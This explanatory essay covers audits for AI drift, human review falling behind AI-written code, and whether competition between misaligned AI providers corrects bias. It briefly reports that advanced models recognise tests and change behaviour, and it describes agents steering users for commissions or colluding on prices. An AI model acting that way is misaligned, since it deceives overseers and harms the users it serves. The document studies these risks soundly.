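### Catching an error is not the same as fixing it

Even when officials catch an error, the agency may not correct it. A reader's comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* mentions slow responses as well as the fear of liability. Suppose officials catch 75% of errors in both January and December. In January their managers correct 80% of the decisions they report, but by December a backlog and a lawsuit have reduced this to 40%. The share of all errors that the agency fixes has fallen from 60% to 30%, although the catch rate has not changed.

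The agency could follow each planted error until someone corrects the decision, and record how long this takes. That would reveal delays caused by the backlog but might miss those caused by fear of liability, because managers lose nothing by admitting an error once they learn it was a test. The agency would also need to study real errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track how many AI-written outputs turn out to be defective, grouped by how closely people reviewed them. The agency could similarly count the decisions that courts later overturned, grouped by how closely people had reviewed them. It would have to wait for the courts, though, and the figures would omit claimants who never appealed.

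### When AI writes faster than people can review

Reviewers can catch errors only in work they look at. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

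The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests with any human review had fallen from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review had risen from about 19% to about 84%. The share with human comments had fallen from about 39% to about 21%.

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, while the number with written human comments rose from 39 to about 65, so people were reviewing more code but still falling behind. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those written with AI were as likely as others to receive a human review.

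Despite this change, the company's usual quality measures hardly moved. The share of pull requests that it merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because engineers would have reverted many more changes if the new code had kept breaking the product.

It is much weaker evidence against a gradual decline. The merge rate shows how many changes passed review, but review had become partly automatic. Reverts include only changes that someone noticed were causing problems and decided to undo. A change that made the software slightly harder to maintain, or that served a few unusual customers badly, might affect neither figure. He and colleagues also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have had more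 time to fix old bugs, or the new code may have contained more bugs, and the data don't show which.

The company did not limit its spending on AI tools, so the shift may be smaller elsewhere. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code increased while people wrote fewer review comments per line. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

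Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people still understand the work they approve. Independent auditors would choose a piece of AI research or software and question the team responsible, who would have to answer without AI help. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work.

If a proportion f of the work would fail, the number of random audits needed for a probability p of finding at least one failure is

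n = ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − f), rounded up.

A 99% chance of finding at least one failure requires 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail and 90 if 5% would. Finding one failure shows that a problem exists, but not that it is getting worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%, a company would need more than 400 audits in each period, which is hardly practical. Comprehension audits are therefore better suited to finding a widespread loss of understanding than to tracking a slow one.

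### Repeating the same value audit

Planted errors work only if the testers know the right answer, and reasonable people disagree about many decisions, such as whether to pay a claimant who missed a deadline while caring for a sick parent. A repeated value audit can test for drift in such cases. The agency gives the same cases to each new version of its AI model, then compares the answers with a fixed human standard and with those of a fresh human panel.

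Suppose that in 2026 a panel of citizens decides 500 difficult claims, and the agency's AI agrees with the panel on 90% of them. In 2029 the agency gives the same claims to its current AI and to a new panel chosen in the same way. It could get any of these results:

| What changed by 2029 | AI agrees with the 2026 panel | AI agrees with the 2029 panel | The two panels agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% | 96% |
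| Only the AI | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| Only people | 90% | 80% | 86% |
| Both, in the same direction | 80% | 90% | 86% |

The panels agree on 96% of claims even when nothing has changed, because two groups of people rarely agree on everything. With only the 2026 panel, the agency couldn't tell whether the AI had changed alone or together with the public, since agreement falls to 80% in both cases. With only the 2029 panel, it couldn't tell whether the AI or the public had changed. It needs both panels, and even then the last row is hard to judge, because the AI may have influenced how people's standards changed.

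Using the same claims each time also makes the audit more sensitive. Suppose agreement with the 2026 panel falls from 450 of 500 claims to 425, because the new model newly disagrees on 30 claims and newly agrees on 5. The standard error of the change is about √(30 + 5) ≈ 5.9 claims, so the fall of 25 is more than four standard errors. If each audit used a different set of 500 claims, the standard error would be about 10 claims, and the same fall would be much weaker evidence of a change.

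The agency would have to keep the claims secret, since a new model could otherwise learn the expected answers during training. It should also give the model the same instructions as in its daily work and ask each question several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Mixing the audit claims with real ones would make the test harder to recognise.

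The year of feedback on Claude falls short of such an audit. The researchers used the same rating scheme throughout, but the models, users and conversations all changed. They could better separate the effects of these changes by giving each version of Claude the same opening requests from users. They couldn't replay whole conversations this way, because a user's second message depends on the AI's first answer. *Who's in Charge?* also cites Huang and colleagues (2025), who studied the values that Claude 3 and 3.5 models expressed in real use. Repeating that study on later models would help show whether those values have shifted.

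An audit should also check how much the answers vary. According to two 2024 studies cited in *Who's in Charge?*, using AI assistants can make people's work more alike. Suppose 60 of 100 officials would approve a borderline claim and 40 would refuse it. An AI that approved every such claim would agree with the majority, but the minority's view would disappear from the agency's decisions. Claimants might welcome this, because the result would no longer depend on which official read their file. But if the agency asked 100 people for ideas for reforming the benefits system and they all consulted the same AI, the same uniformity would be a loss.

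## When would competition between AI providers correct misalignment?

An audit can show that an AI system has drifted, but someone still has to correct it. Customers can sometimes correct drift without an audit, because they can stop paying for a product that serves them badly.

### The ordinary economic case

Suppose subscribers to a shopping assistant each pay $100 a year, and its provider could earn another $10 per subscriber by steering them towards shops that pay a commission. If we ignore running costs, steering raises the provider's income only if fewer than about 9% of subscribers leave because of it. The provider also risks its reputation, since one subscriber who discovers the commissions can warn thousands of others. A rival can also launch an assistant that takes no commissions, so unhappy subscribers have an alternative.

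Liability can make harming subscribers unprofitable even if none of them leave. Suppose steering earns the provider $10 per subscriber and costs each subscriber $50 in worse purchases. If courts make the provider compensate one subscriber in four, it pays an average of $12.50 per subscriber and loses money. If they make it compensate only one in ten, it pays an average of $5 and steering is still profitable.

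People also disagree about who should pay for harm an AI causes. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a book chapter on AI agents in markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe a choice between holding people liable when they rely carelessly on an AI and holding its developer liable regardless of fault. They consider the European Union's 2024 product liability directive the most advanced attempt to address such questions. The directive covers software updates, which matters for drift because a product can become harmful long after it is sold.

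The economic case for competition is attractive because nobody has to write down what people value. A subscriber only has to notice that the groceries their AI assistant buys are getting worse and that another assistant buys better ones. But if the decline is too slow to notice, or comparing assistants takes a whole weekend, most subscribers will stay.

### When AI agents do the shopping around

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that transaction costs, such as the effort of finding prices and negotiating contracts, shape how people organise firms and markets. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to reduce these costs dramatically, because software can search, compare and bargain for almost nothing.

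For example, suppose plumbers quote prices spread evenly between $100 and $200 for the same job. The lowest of n quotes then averages 100 + 100/(n + 1) dollars. If each phone call takes $5 worth of a customer's time, it makes sense to stop after three or four calls, and the lowest of three quotes averages $125. If an AI agent can get a quote for five cents, it makes sense to ask 44 plumbers, and the lowest quote averages about $102. An expensive plumber would then find it much harder to find customers who hadn't compared quotes.

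Agents can also bargain for longer than people, since they don't get tired or need the time for other things. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts negotiating summer 2027 rentals in January 2026 and holds many such negotiations at once. An agent that has learned from millions of transactions could give someone who buys a house once a decade the knowledge of a professional.

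They think the benefits would be greatest where companies profit from customers' mistakes, such as when people choose phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones. An AI agent could choose a suitable contract and ignore uninformative advertising. Producers would then get a clearer signal of what people want and have more reason to invest in making it. If this happened across the economy, it would counteract drift in which companies get better at persuading customers than at serving them.

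The chapter doesn't test its argument, and it leaves the overall effect on welfare as an empirical question. It also describes several ways the benefits could disappear. A platform may supply the agent itself and steer customers towards its own offers. Sellers may make their prices harder to compare. If every customer asks 44 plumbers instead of three, each plumber receives about 15 times as many requests and may stop answering carefully. The internet is also a discouraging precedent, because many economists expected it to eliminate price differences between sellers, and it largely didn't.

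An agent also needs to know what its principal wants. Shahidi and colleagues point out that this is fairly easy when the principal is selling a house and wants a high price and a quick sale, but much harder when the principal is buying one and may care about dozens of things. An agent that compares plumbers only by price would reward the cheapest one, even if the repaired pipe leaks a year later.

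Most people will get their agent from a company with its own interests. They could use a second agent to check the first, but that one would come from a company too. It would therefore be useful to know whether competition can protect people even when every provider is misaligned.

### A theorem about misaligned providers

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that competition between AI providers can correct misalignment under certain conditions. They represent what each party wants as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number from 0 to 1. An outcome consists of an action *a* that the user takes and a state of the world *y* that she can't see directly. For a doctor, *a* might be the drug she prescribes and *y* the patient's condition.

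Let u be the user's utility function and U₁, …, Uₖ those of the k providers. The convex hull condition holds with error ε if there are weights w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative and all adding up to one, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. In words, some weighted average of the providers' objectives, after we add the same constant everywhere, is never further than ε from the user's own objective. The convex hull is the set of all such weighted averages. No provider has to be close to the user individually, and the user never has to know the weights.

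The game has four steps:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its model will reply at any point in any conversation. Deploying a model with fixed weights is roughly such a commitment.
2. The user learns these rules and decides how to question the models and how to act on the answers.
3. A case arises. The user observes some facts about it, and the models observe others.
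4. They converse, the user acts, and everyone receives their utility.

Providers in this game care about what the user does, whether or not she used their model to decide. Collina and colleagues study its Nash equilibria, in which no provider could do better by changing only its own rule. They compare the user's result with what she would get from a single AI with exactly her objective.

### Two drug companies and a doctor

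Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with medical AIs that favour good treatment but also favour their sponsors' drugs. Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and each suits half of all patients slightly better. Each drug's company sponsors one AI, which adds 0.2 to the value of its sponsor's drug and subtracts 0.2 from the rival's.

| Outcome | Doctor | AI sponsored by A | AI sponsored by B | Average of the two AIs |
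|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A for a patient it suits | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Drug B for a patient who needs A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Drug A for a patient who needs B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Drug B for a patient it suits | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Each AI prefers its sponsor's drug for every patient, so neither is well aligned. But their biases cancel when their objectives are averaged, and the result is exactly the doctor's objective, so the condition holds with ε = 0.

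Competition then works like a price war. Suppose the doctor chooses one AI, and both start by recommending the sponsor's drug to everyone. She learns nothing about her patients and gets 0.65 on average. If she follows company A's AI, company B gets only 0.45. B can do better by making its AI slightly more honest, so that it recommends drug A to a few of the patients who need it. The doctor gains by switching to B's AI, so A has to make its own AI more honest still. This ends only when at least one AI recommends the right drug to every patient. The doctor then gets 0.7, and so does each company, compared with 0.85 if it had a monopoly and 0.45 if its rival did.

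Now suppose both companies have a stake in drug A. Both AIs add 0.2 to the value of A and leave B unchanged, so every weighted average overvalues A by 0.2. The best constant correction is to subtract 0.1 everywhere. This leaves A overvalued by 0.1 and B undervalued by 0.1, so the error is ε = 0.1.

Each company now gets 0.85 from recommending A to everyone and would get only 0.80 from honest advice, so neither has a reason to become honest, even though honesty would win it the doctor. She could remain at 0.65 indefinitely. Honest advice from both AIs would also be an equilibrium, because a company that introduced a bias would just lose her to the other, but nothing in the game pushes the market towards it.

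A new entrant with the opposite bias could change this. If a third AI added 0.2 to the value of drug B, weighting it equally with one of the others would overvalue both drugs by 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 would then recover the doctor's objective exactly. The entrant wouldn't need to be any more honest than the others to help her.

Biases that competing AIs share are harder to cancel. Suppose exercise is a third option, and the original two AIs, with opposing sponsors, both undervalue it by 0.2 because neither company sells it. Their average is right for A and B but still too low for exercise, leaving an error of 0.1. Competition between drug companies can therefore produce excellent advice about which drug to take, even when the advice about whether to take one is poor.

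### Why the theorem works, and its three versions

The proof uses the same reasoning as the price war. Suppose the user is doing worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI. Any provider could win her over by deploying the model that a perfectly aligned provider would choose. In equilibrium, no provider wants to do this, so each must like the present outcome at least as much as the aligned one. The present outcome must then score at least as high as the aligned one on any weighted average of the providers' objectives. One such average is within ε of the user's own objective, so she can't be losing more than 2ε, because that average can misvalue each of the two outcomes by at most ε.

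Collina and colleagues prove three versions, which differ in how the user behaves. All of them need the convex hull condition.

| What the user does | What else the result assumes | What she gets in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Consults all the AIs and makes the best use of their answers | A perfectly aligned AI could lead her to the best action | Within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI would give her |
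| Consults all the AIs, honestly reports her current estimate of each option, then chooses with some randomness | Her information and the AIs' are substitutes | Within 2ε of the best possible result, minus losses from poor estimates and random choices |
| Tests the AIs, then uses only the best one | Nothing further | Within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI would give her |

The second version uses a common model of people who make mistakes, in which they are more likely to choose better options but not certain to. Information is a substitute if it adds less once someone has the other party's information. For example, the doctor and the AI might both see imperfect signs of the same infection. Their information would not be a substitute if the doctor knew that a patient had an allergy and only the AI knew which drug contained the allergen.

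The second version also gives no useful guarantee for a conversation of ordinary length. With three options and a 1% chance of failure, its formulas require about 900 trillion rounds to guarantee that the user's estimates are within 0.1 of the truth. This is a worst-case bound, and real conversations could converge much faster.

The third version is the most relevant to existing markets, because employers often test several AI products and sign a contract with one. It guarantees only that the user does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI under the same limits on conversation, and her decision may still be far from the best possible one.

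Consulting several AIs isn't enough to correct misalignment if the providers ignore each other. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge's utility is 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and it always equals the sum of the lawyers' utilities. If each lawyer acts as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer presents every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones as innocent, which is just convincing enough for the judge to acquit them.

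The judge then gets 5/3 on average instead of 2, which is no better than if she had convicted everyone without listening. So a user who asks three chatbots the same question can't rely on the theorem unless the chatbots' developers are competing to influence decisions like hers.

### Do weighted averages of real models come close to people?

Collina and colleagues tested the convex hull condition on three datasets. For each, they compared the best single model, a simple average of the models and the best weighted combination. They fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest.

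The first test used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, played an ordinary person and scored how right each action was. Another model rephrased its instructions in 100 ways, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the scenarios again under each version to represent 100 imperfectly aligned providers. The best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single version. The second test used film ratings from MovieLens. Here the target was the average rating from real people, and 100 versions of the model again represented the providers. The best combination reduced the squared error by about 71%, or about 75% if the weights didn't have to add up to one.

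These improvements are smaller in the original units than in squared error. A 52% fall in squared error means the typical error fell by about 31%, and a 71% fall means it fell by about 46%. A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single model. The weighted combination works because some models get much more weight than others. When the weights could add up to any total, on average only about 18 of the 100 models on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens had any weight.

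Rephrasing one instruction produces fairly similar providers, so Collina and colleagues repeated both tests with more distinct characters, including a utilitarian, a legal analyst and fans of different film genres. The results were similar.

The third test used OpinionQA, which contains answers from individual people and nine language models to American opinion surveys. Collina and colleagues took 50 random respondents from each of four surveys and tried to reproduce each person's answers with a weighted combination of the models. The best combination consistently had lower error than the best single model, and adding models generally reduced the error further.

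These tests make the condition more plausible, but they don't show that it holds closely enough to be useful. The theorem limits ε, the largest error over all outcomes, while the tests measure the average squared error. A combination that is right about 99 films and badly wrong about one can have a small average error and a large ε. The proof allows a slightly weaker condition, covering only outcomes that could occur in equilibrium or with a perfectly aligned AI, but the tests didn't measure that either. On ETHICS, the same model played the person and all the providers, so any bias in that model would have gone undetected. OpinionQA is the most convincing test because it compares many different models with real individuals, although those models weren't competing for anyone.

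In another experiment, Collina and colleagues tested the outcome of the game using tables of utilities for a user and five or six providers. They invented two of the tables and based a third on MovieLens, with providers that represented fans of different genres. Each provider started with the rules that suited it best. The providers then took turns, and each changed its rules if doing so would win the user and leave it better off. Collina and colleagues also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user.

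The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, as the proof guarantees. She sometimes did exactly that well, so the bound can't be improved in general, but in most cases she did better. Adding providers helped, and going from one to two usually made a large difference. In about a quarter of the MovieLens groups, taking turns led to a better result than the worst equilibrium. The findings after the first are more informative, but they come from small tables of numbers in which every provider calculated its best response perfectly.

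### Can users tell which provider is better?

The theorem assumes that the user knows how each model behaves and can work out which one serves her best. Suppose the doctor's utilities are chances of recovery. With an AI that recommends drug A to everyone, 65% of her patients recover, and with an honest one, 70% do. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, she would need to treat almost 1,400 patients with each AI. Few doctors could do this even to compare two products.

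Testing the advice directly is much easier. A medical association could collect 20 old cases in which specialists agree on the right drug, ten for each drug. The AI that always recommends A would get ten of them wrong, and every doctor could read the result. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for this kind of information about AI agents but warn that providers may learn to score well on published tests.

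If users notice only large differences, competition corrects only large biases. Suppose the doctor switches only when another AI would improve her average result by at least 0.02. The AI sponsored by A can then recommend drug A to almost 40% of the patients who need B without losing her, even to a perfectly honest rival. Nearly a fifth of all her patients would get the wrong drug.

The proof still works if users ignore improvements up to some threshold, but the guarantee is weaker, because the user may lose as much as the threshold or 2ε, whichever is larger. This matters most when drift is gradual. The Coasean argument supports the theorem here, since better tests and AI agents that compare products could lower the threshold.

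### Are the providers' biases different enough?

The theorem needs biases that offset each other. Drug companies' commercial interests do this naturally, because a sale for one is often a lost sale for another. Accidental errors could offset each other too. Collina and colleagues show that if providers all aim at the user's objective and miss it independently, with no tendency to miss in one direction, a simple average of enough providers will come close to it. With k providers, the condition holds with error ε, except with probability δ, if

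k > ln(2 × actions × states/δ)/(2ε²).

For three drugs, ten possible conditions, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this gives 355 providers. If an error of 0.2 is acceptable, 89 will do. Fewer would be enough if each provider's errors were small, and a well-chosen weighted average might need fewer still. But these numbers apply when providers' errors are independent. Developers who train their models on similar data may well make similar mistakes, and adding providers that share a bias doesn't reduce that bias.

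Competition for paying users can help correct a shared bias. In the theorem, a company cares only about which drug the doctor prescribes, but many providers also earn a fee from each user. Suppose both AIs favour drug A, and the doctor pays a small fee to whichever she uses. The company she doesn't use could offer slightly more honest advice, lose a tiny amount on drug sales and gain the fee. Its rival would then do the same, and the two would resume competing on honesty. If she noticed every improvement, even a very small fee would eliminate the shared bias. This works only if she can recognise honest advice, which is harder when every product she has used has the same bias.

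### Do providers keep their commitments, and who else is affected?

In the game, a provider can't change its model after the user has chosen it. Collina and colleagues justify this by pointing out that training a model is expensive and that its weights are fixed once a company deploys it. But a provider can update a product, or change its instructions, after customers have signed a contract. Suppose the doctor tests both AIs in January and picks the honest one. If its provider quietly makes it favour drug A in March, her January test no longer protects her. She could repeat the test every month, or insist on a contract that fixes the version of the model. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that AI agents which change over time may need a different theory, one that doesn't assume providers commit to a fixed model.

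The theorem's guarantee also covers only the user's own objective. Suppose a doctor cares about curing each patient quickly, and a powerful antibiotic does this slightly better than a mild one. Overusing the powerful one helps bacteria become resistant, which harms other people years later. An AI perfectly aligned with the doctor would still recommend it, and competition would push every provider towards the same advice. This outcome is a success by the theorem's standard, even though the harm to other people is an externality.

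The people an AI makes decisions about may not count as users either. If a benefits agency chooses between AI providers, the theorem is about the agency's objective, and claimants can't switch to a provider that would treat them more fairly. If the agency mainly wants to cut costs, competition will give it an AI that does that very well.

### From one user to many

A single user can stand in for many people only if they all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to users who want different things. The result depends on whether providers can treat each user separately.

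If they can, the guarantee still holds under a similar condition. Each provider's objective has to split into a separate part for each user, and a weighted combination of the providers' parts for each user has to come close to that user's objective. Every user then does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned AI that has only the information those providers have in common. If one provider has much better data than the others, users aren't guaranteed to benefit from it.

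The requirement that objectives split by user is more restrictive than it looks. A provider that wants as many votes as possible for a candidate meets it, but one that cares only whether the candidate wins does not, because the value of changing one person's vote then depends on how everyone else votes. Providers trying to influence a whole society may often have the second kind of objective.

If every user gets the same model, as with a model that anyone can download, the guarantee can fail. Suppose there are two providers and two users, and each provider wants a different user to be well informed. Each provider gains a little if its preferred user is well informed, but gains more if the other user stays uninformed. A model that informs one user informs both, so neither provider gains by revealing anything useful. Both users do badly, even though the condition for the personalised case holds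 exactly.

A new user can also make a market worse for existing users. In another example from Collina and colleagues, a provider tells its only user which of two equally likely states is true, and the user gets a payoff of 1. When a second user arrives whom the provider would prefer to keep uninformed, the provider stops revealing the state to either of them, and the first user's best option is a safe choice worth 2/3. This example has only one provider, so no rival could take advantage of its silence. With personalised models, a new user does not weaken the earlier users' guarantee.

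The follow-up tested more directly whether the condition for personalised models is realistic. It used OpinionQA again, with demographic groups as users, and found that combinations of language models approximated the groups' answers well, though better for some groups than others. A stricter condition, which under further assumptions also protects users of a shared model, was harder to meet, with errors about 40% larger.

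### What happens over time

The theorem shows that, for a single decision, a user can get nearly everything a perfectly aligned AI would give her, even if no provider is aligned. But it applies to a market that has already reached equilibrium. It doesn't cover how long that takes, and Collina and colleagues point out that such equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games. If providers change their models every few months, the market may never reach equilibrium.

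The theorem also assumes that everyone's objectives are fixed, whereas gradual drift could change them. Suppose the providers' objectives offset each other perfectly today, but every provider comes to overvalue the same kind of action by an extra 0.02 each year. After the best constant correction, ε grows by 0.01 a year and reaches 0.1 after ten years, when the user could be losing up to 0.2 on each decision. Competition could be as fierce as before, and customers who compared the providers would see little change because all of them had moved together.

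One decision can also affect the next, which the theorem leaves out. Doctors who come to depend on AI, for example, may find it harder to judge the next provider.

Collina and colleagues ask how people could audit whether the models on the market still satisfy the condition. One way would be to repeat the OpinionQA test every year with new answers from people and the leading models. If the best weighted combination of the models' answers fitted people's answers less well each year, the models would be drifting away from people together, and more competition between the same providers would be unlikely to fix it. As with the repeated value audit, the auditor would also need people's answers from years earlier, in case people were adopting the models' views.

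## When would competition reward misalignment instead?

Competition corrects an AI provider's bias when honest products earn more than dishonest ones, but it rewards the bias when the provider can earn more by serving people badly. In that case, more rivals can make the bias worse, because they reduce profit margins, and a company with thin margins can't afford to turn down the extra income.

### What the first welfare theorem covers

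The best-known argument for competitive markets is the first welfare theorem, which the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in a general form in the 1950s. It applies when nobody is large enough to influence prices, everything people care about has a price, and buyers know what they are getting. In equilibrium, such a market is efficient, meaning nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

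An efficient market can still neglect most people, because it responds to what people want only if they can pay for it. Suppose a town generates 100 units of electricity a day. Households account for 90% of the town's spending and AI-run companies for the rest, and everyone spends the same fraction of their budget on electricity. Households then get 90 units. If their share of spending falls to 40%, they get 40 units. Both results are efficient, since a household could get another unit only if a company got one less.

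In the textbook model, households own the companies, so a company buys electricity only to earn money for people. Researchers disagree about whether this would stay true if AI ran the companies.

The theorem also assumes that buyers choose what they prefer. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider what happens when AI agents choose for buyers and get the buyers' preferences slightly wrong. Each buyer ends up with a worse basket of goods. The mistakes can also change total demand, so that prices no longer reflect what people want and producers make the wrong things. This effect on prices disappears if the market is large and the agents' mistakes are independent and average to zero.

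As in the example of the 400 benefits offices, a shared bias doesn't average out. If the AI agents of 10,000 families each buy one loaf too many a week, bakers may build ovens for bread that nobody wants.

Such mistakes don't always leave people worse off. Hadfield and Koh describe models in which the gap between what people want and what their agents buy pushes prices down, and consumers can gain overall despite the mistakes.

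### When buyers can't judge quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. His example was the used-car market, where a bad car is called a "lemon".

The same could happen with AI assistants. Suppose half the providers are careful, and their assistants cost $80 a year to run and are worth $100 to a customer. The other half are careless, and their assistants cost $20 and are worth $40. Customers who can't tell which is which will pay at most the average value, $70. Careful providers lose $10 on every customer at that price, so they leave the market. Customers then realise only careless assistants remain and pay no more than $40, although they would have paid $90 for a careful one.

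Guarantees can solve this. If a careful assistant makes a serious mistake for one customer in 100 each year, and a careless one for one in five, a promise to pay $500 per mistake costs the careful provider $5 per customer each year and the careless one $100. At a price of $95, careful providers make $10 per customer, while careless ones would lose $25 if they offered the same guarantee. Independent tests and a good reputation can also distinguish careful providers from careless ones.

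These remedies work poorly against slow drift. A customer can claim $500 for a missed tax deadline but not for a grocery basket that gets slightly worse each month. Customers may not even complain, just as many Claude users approved of conversations that could have distorted their beliefs.

### Shadow principals

An agent may also work for someone else without its user knowing. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms, advertisers and others whose interests an agent may put ahead of its user's. They expect the problem to grow as agents replace people as visitors to websites. An advertiser gains little from showing a banner ad to an agent, so it may spend its budget on influencing the agent instead.

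Price competition can favour the agent with more shadow principals. For example, two travel assistants might each cost $60 per user a year to run. The first takes no commissions and charges $60. The second collects $50 per user from hotels and charges $10, but its users pay $80 a year more for equally good rooms. They would save $30 a year by switching to the first. But they see the $50 difference in subscription price immediately, while the $80 is spread over a dozen bookings. If more providers start taking commissions, charging $60 without them will become even harder.

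AI could also help users escape. Stocker and Lehr point out that a shopping agent may find better offers and move its user between platforms, if it can get the information it needs. A government could ban the commissions, as Britain did for most investment advice more than a decade ago. Disclosure is a weaker remedy, because users would still have to work out how much each commission had changed the advice.

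Most people would be more exposed than large companies because they will use an agent straight from the provider, whereas a large company can build its own or adapt one with its own data. Stocker and Lehr also raise the possibility of an arms race in which the side with more computing power and skill gets the better bargaining agent. They add that the better an agent serves its user, the more the user trusts and depends on it. After three years of honest service, a travel assistant would therefore be well placed to exploit its users.

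### Harm to outsiders and changes in taste

Competition can also reward negative externalities. A delivery company's AI might save $3 a trip by sending lorries through a village, where each trip does $5 of harm through noise and danger. A rival that avoids the village has to charge $3 more and loses customers, so more lorries go through the village as competition gets stronger.

Coase's work on transaction costs suggests that the villagers could pay the company $4 a trip to take the longer road, which would leave both sides $1 better off. Getting 2,000 villagers to agree used to cost more than it was worth, but AI agents could negotiate for all of them at almost no cost. But each villager would still have a reason to let the neighbours pay, and a poor village might not have the money. A tax of $5 on every trip through the village would achieve the same result without charging the people harmed.

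Markets can also change what people want. For instance, two companion apps might charge by the hour. One encourages its users to see their friends, and they spend half an hour a day on it. The other makes its users feel guilty for leaving, and after a year they want two hours a day. The second app now earns four times as much per user and can outspend its rival on advertising. It even serves its users well, judged by their new preferences. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls this kind of competition "survival of the most addictive". The welfare theorem doesn't address this problem because it takes people's preferences as given.

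*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes criticising the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people who let AI exploit their weaknesses will visibly do badly and lose status and money. Others will do well by choosing products that help them flourish, and later generations will copy these more successful people. This is plausible when the harm appears quickly, but less convincing for something like smoking, which takes decades to kill, so smokers can look successful for most of their lives.

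### Agents that bargain too hard or collude too well

A negotiator who doesn't much want a deal often gets a better one. People have limited control over how much a human negotiator wants a deal, but Hadfield and Koh note that people could, in theory, give an AI agent almost any preferences. They warn that this could start a race to the bottom.

Suppose a house is worth $300,000 to its owner and $340,000 to a buyer. Two reasonable agents might agree on $320,000. If the owner's agent refuses anything under $330,000 and the buyer's agent is flexible, the owner gets at least $10,000 more. The buyer has the same incentive to use an agent that refuses to pay more than $310,000. If both use stubborn agents, the sale falls through even though each agent followed its instructions perfectly, and the owner and buyer together lose the $40,000 that a deal would have created.

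AI also makes a new solution possible. Agents may be able to read each other's source code, so an agent could commit to being reasonable with any agent whose code contains the same commitment. Hadfield and Koh cite theoretical work showing that this can sustain cooperation even between strangers who deal only once.

Cooperation between agents can be harmful too. A provider might sell competing shops a pricing agent that keeps prices high when other shops also use it. Shops would want this agent because it raises their profits, and the shoppers who pay more aren't the provider's customers. Competition between providers would then reward those whose agents best kept shops from competing. Competition authorities could ban such agents, but Hadfield and Koh say that detecting them will require a better understanding of how algorithms learn to collude.

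### How fast would companies without human review take over?

Harmful practices can spread even if most companies reject them, because the companies that adopt them may grow faster. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose out to those that let AI decide.

How quickly this happens depends on how large the advantage is. Suppose firms without human review start with 1% of a market. Their odds, meaning their market share divided by everyone else's, are 1 to 99. If those odds grow by a fraction s each year, the firms reach half the market after

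t = ln(99)/ln(1 + s) years.

| Yearly growth in odds | Years from 1% to half the market |
|---|---|
| 1% | 462 |
| 5% | 94 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 50% | 11 |

With growth of 5% a year, these firms would have only about 4% of the market after 30 years, which leaves plenty of time to study them and change the law. With growth of 50% a year, a regulator that spent ten years gathering evidence would act too late.

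The advantage also has to last. If the odds grow by 50% a year for five years and then stop growing, the firms end up with 7% of the market. If the growth rate instead halves every year, from 50% to 25% and so on, their share never passes about 2.4%. The advantage might shrink, for example, because rivals drop their own human reviewers to catch up. In that case, dropping reviewers spreads even faster, because existing firms do it without waiting for new ones to outgrow them.

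It is still unclear how large the advantage is. The software company that He and colleagues studied tripled its output with less human review and no clear loss of quality. But McKinsey found no rise in the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit, which suggests most firms haven't yet gained a large advantage.

### What could cancel the advantage

A firm that skips review could lose more from mistakes than it saves. Suppose skipping review would otherwise raise these firms' odds by 20% a year, but each year one in ten of them makes a mistake that halves its sales. Their odds then grow by about 14% a year, and they take 35 years to reach half the market instead of 25. If one in three firms makes such a mistake each year, the advantage disappears.

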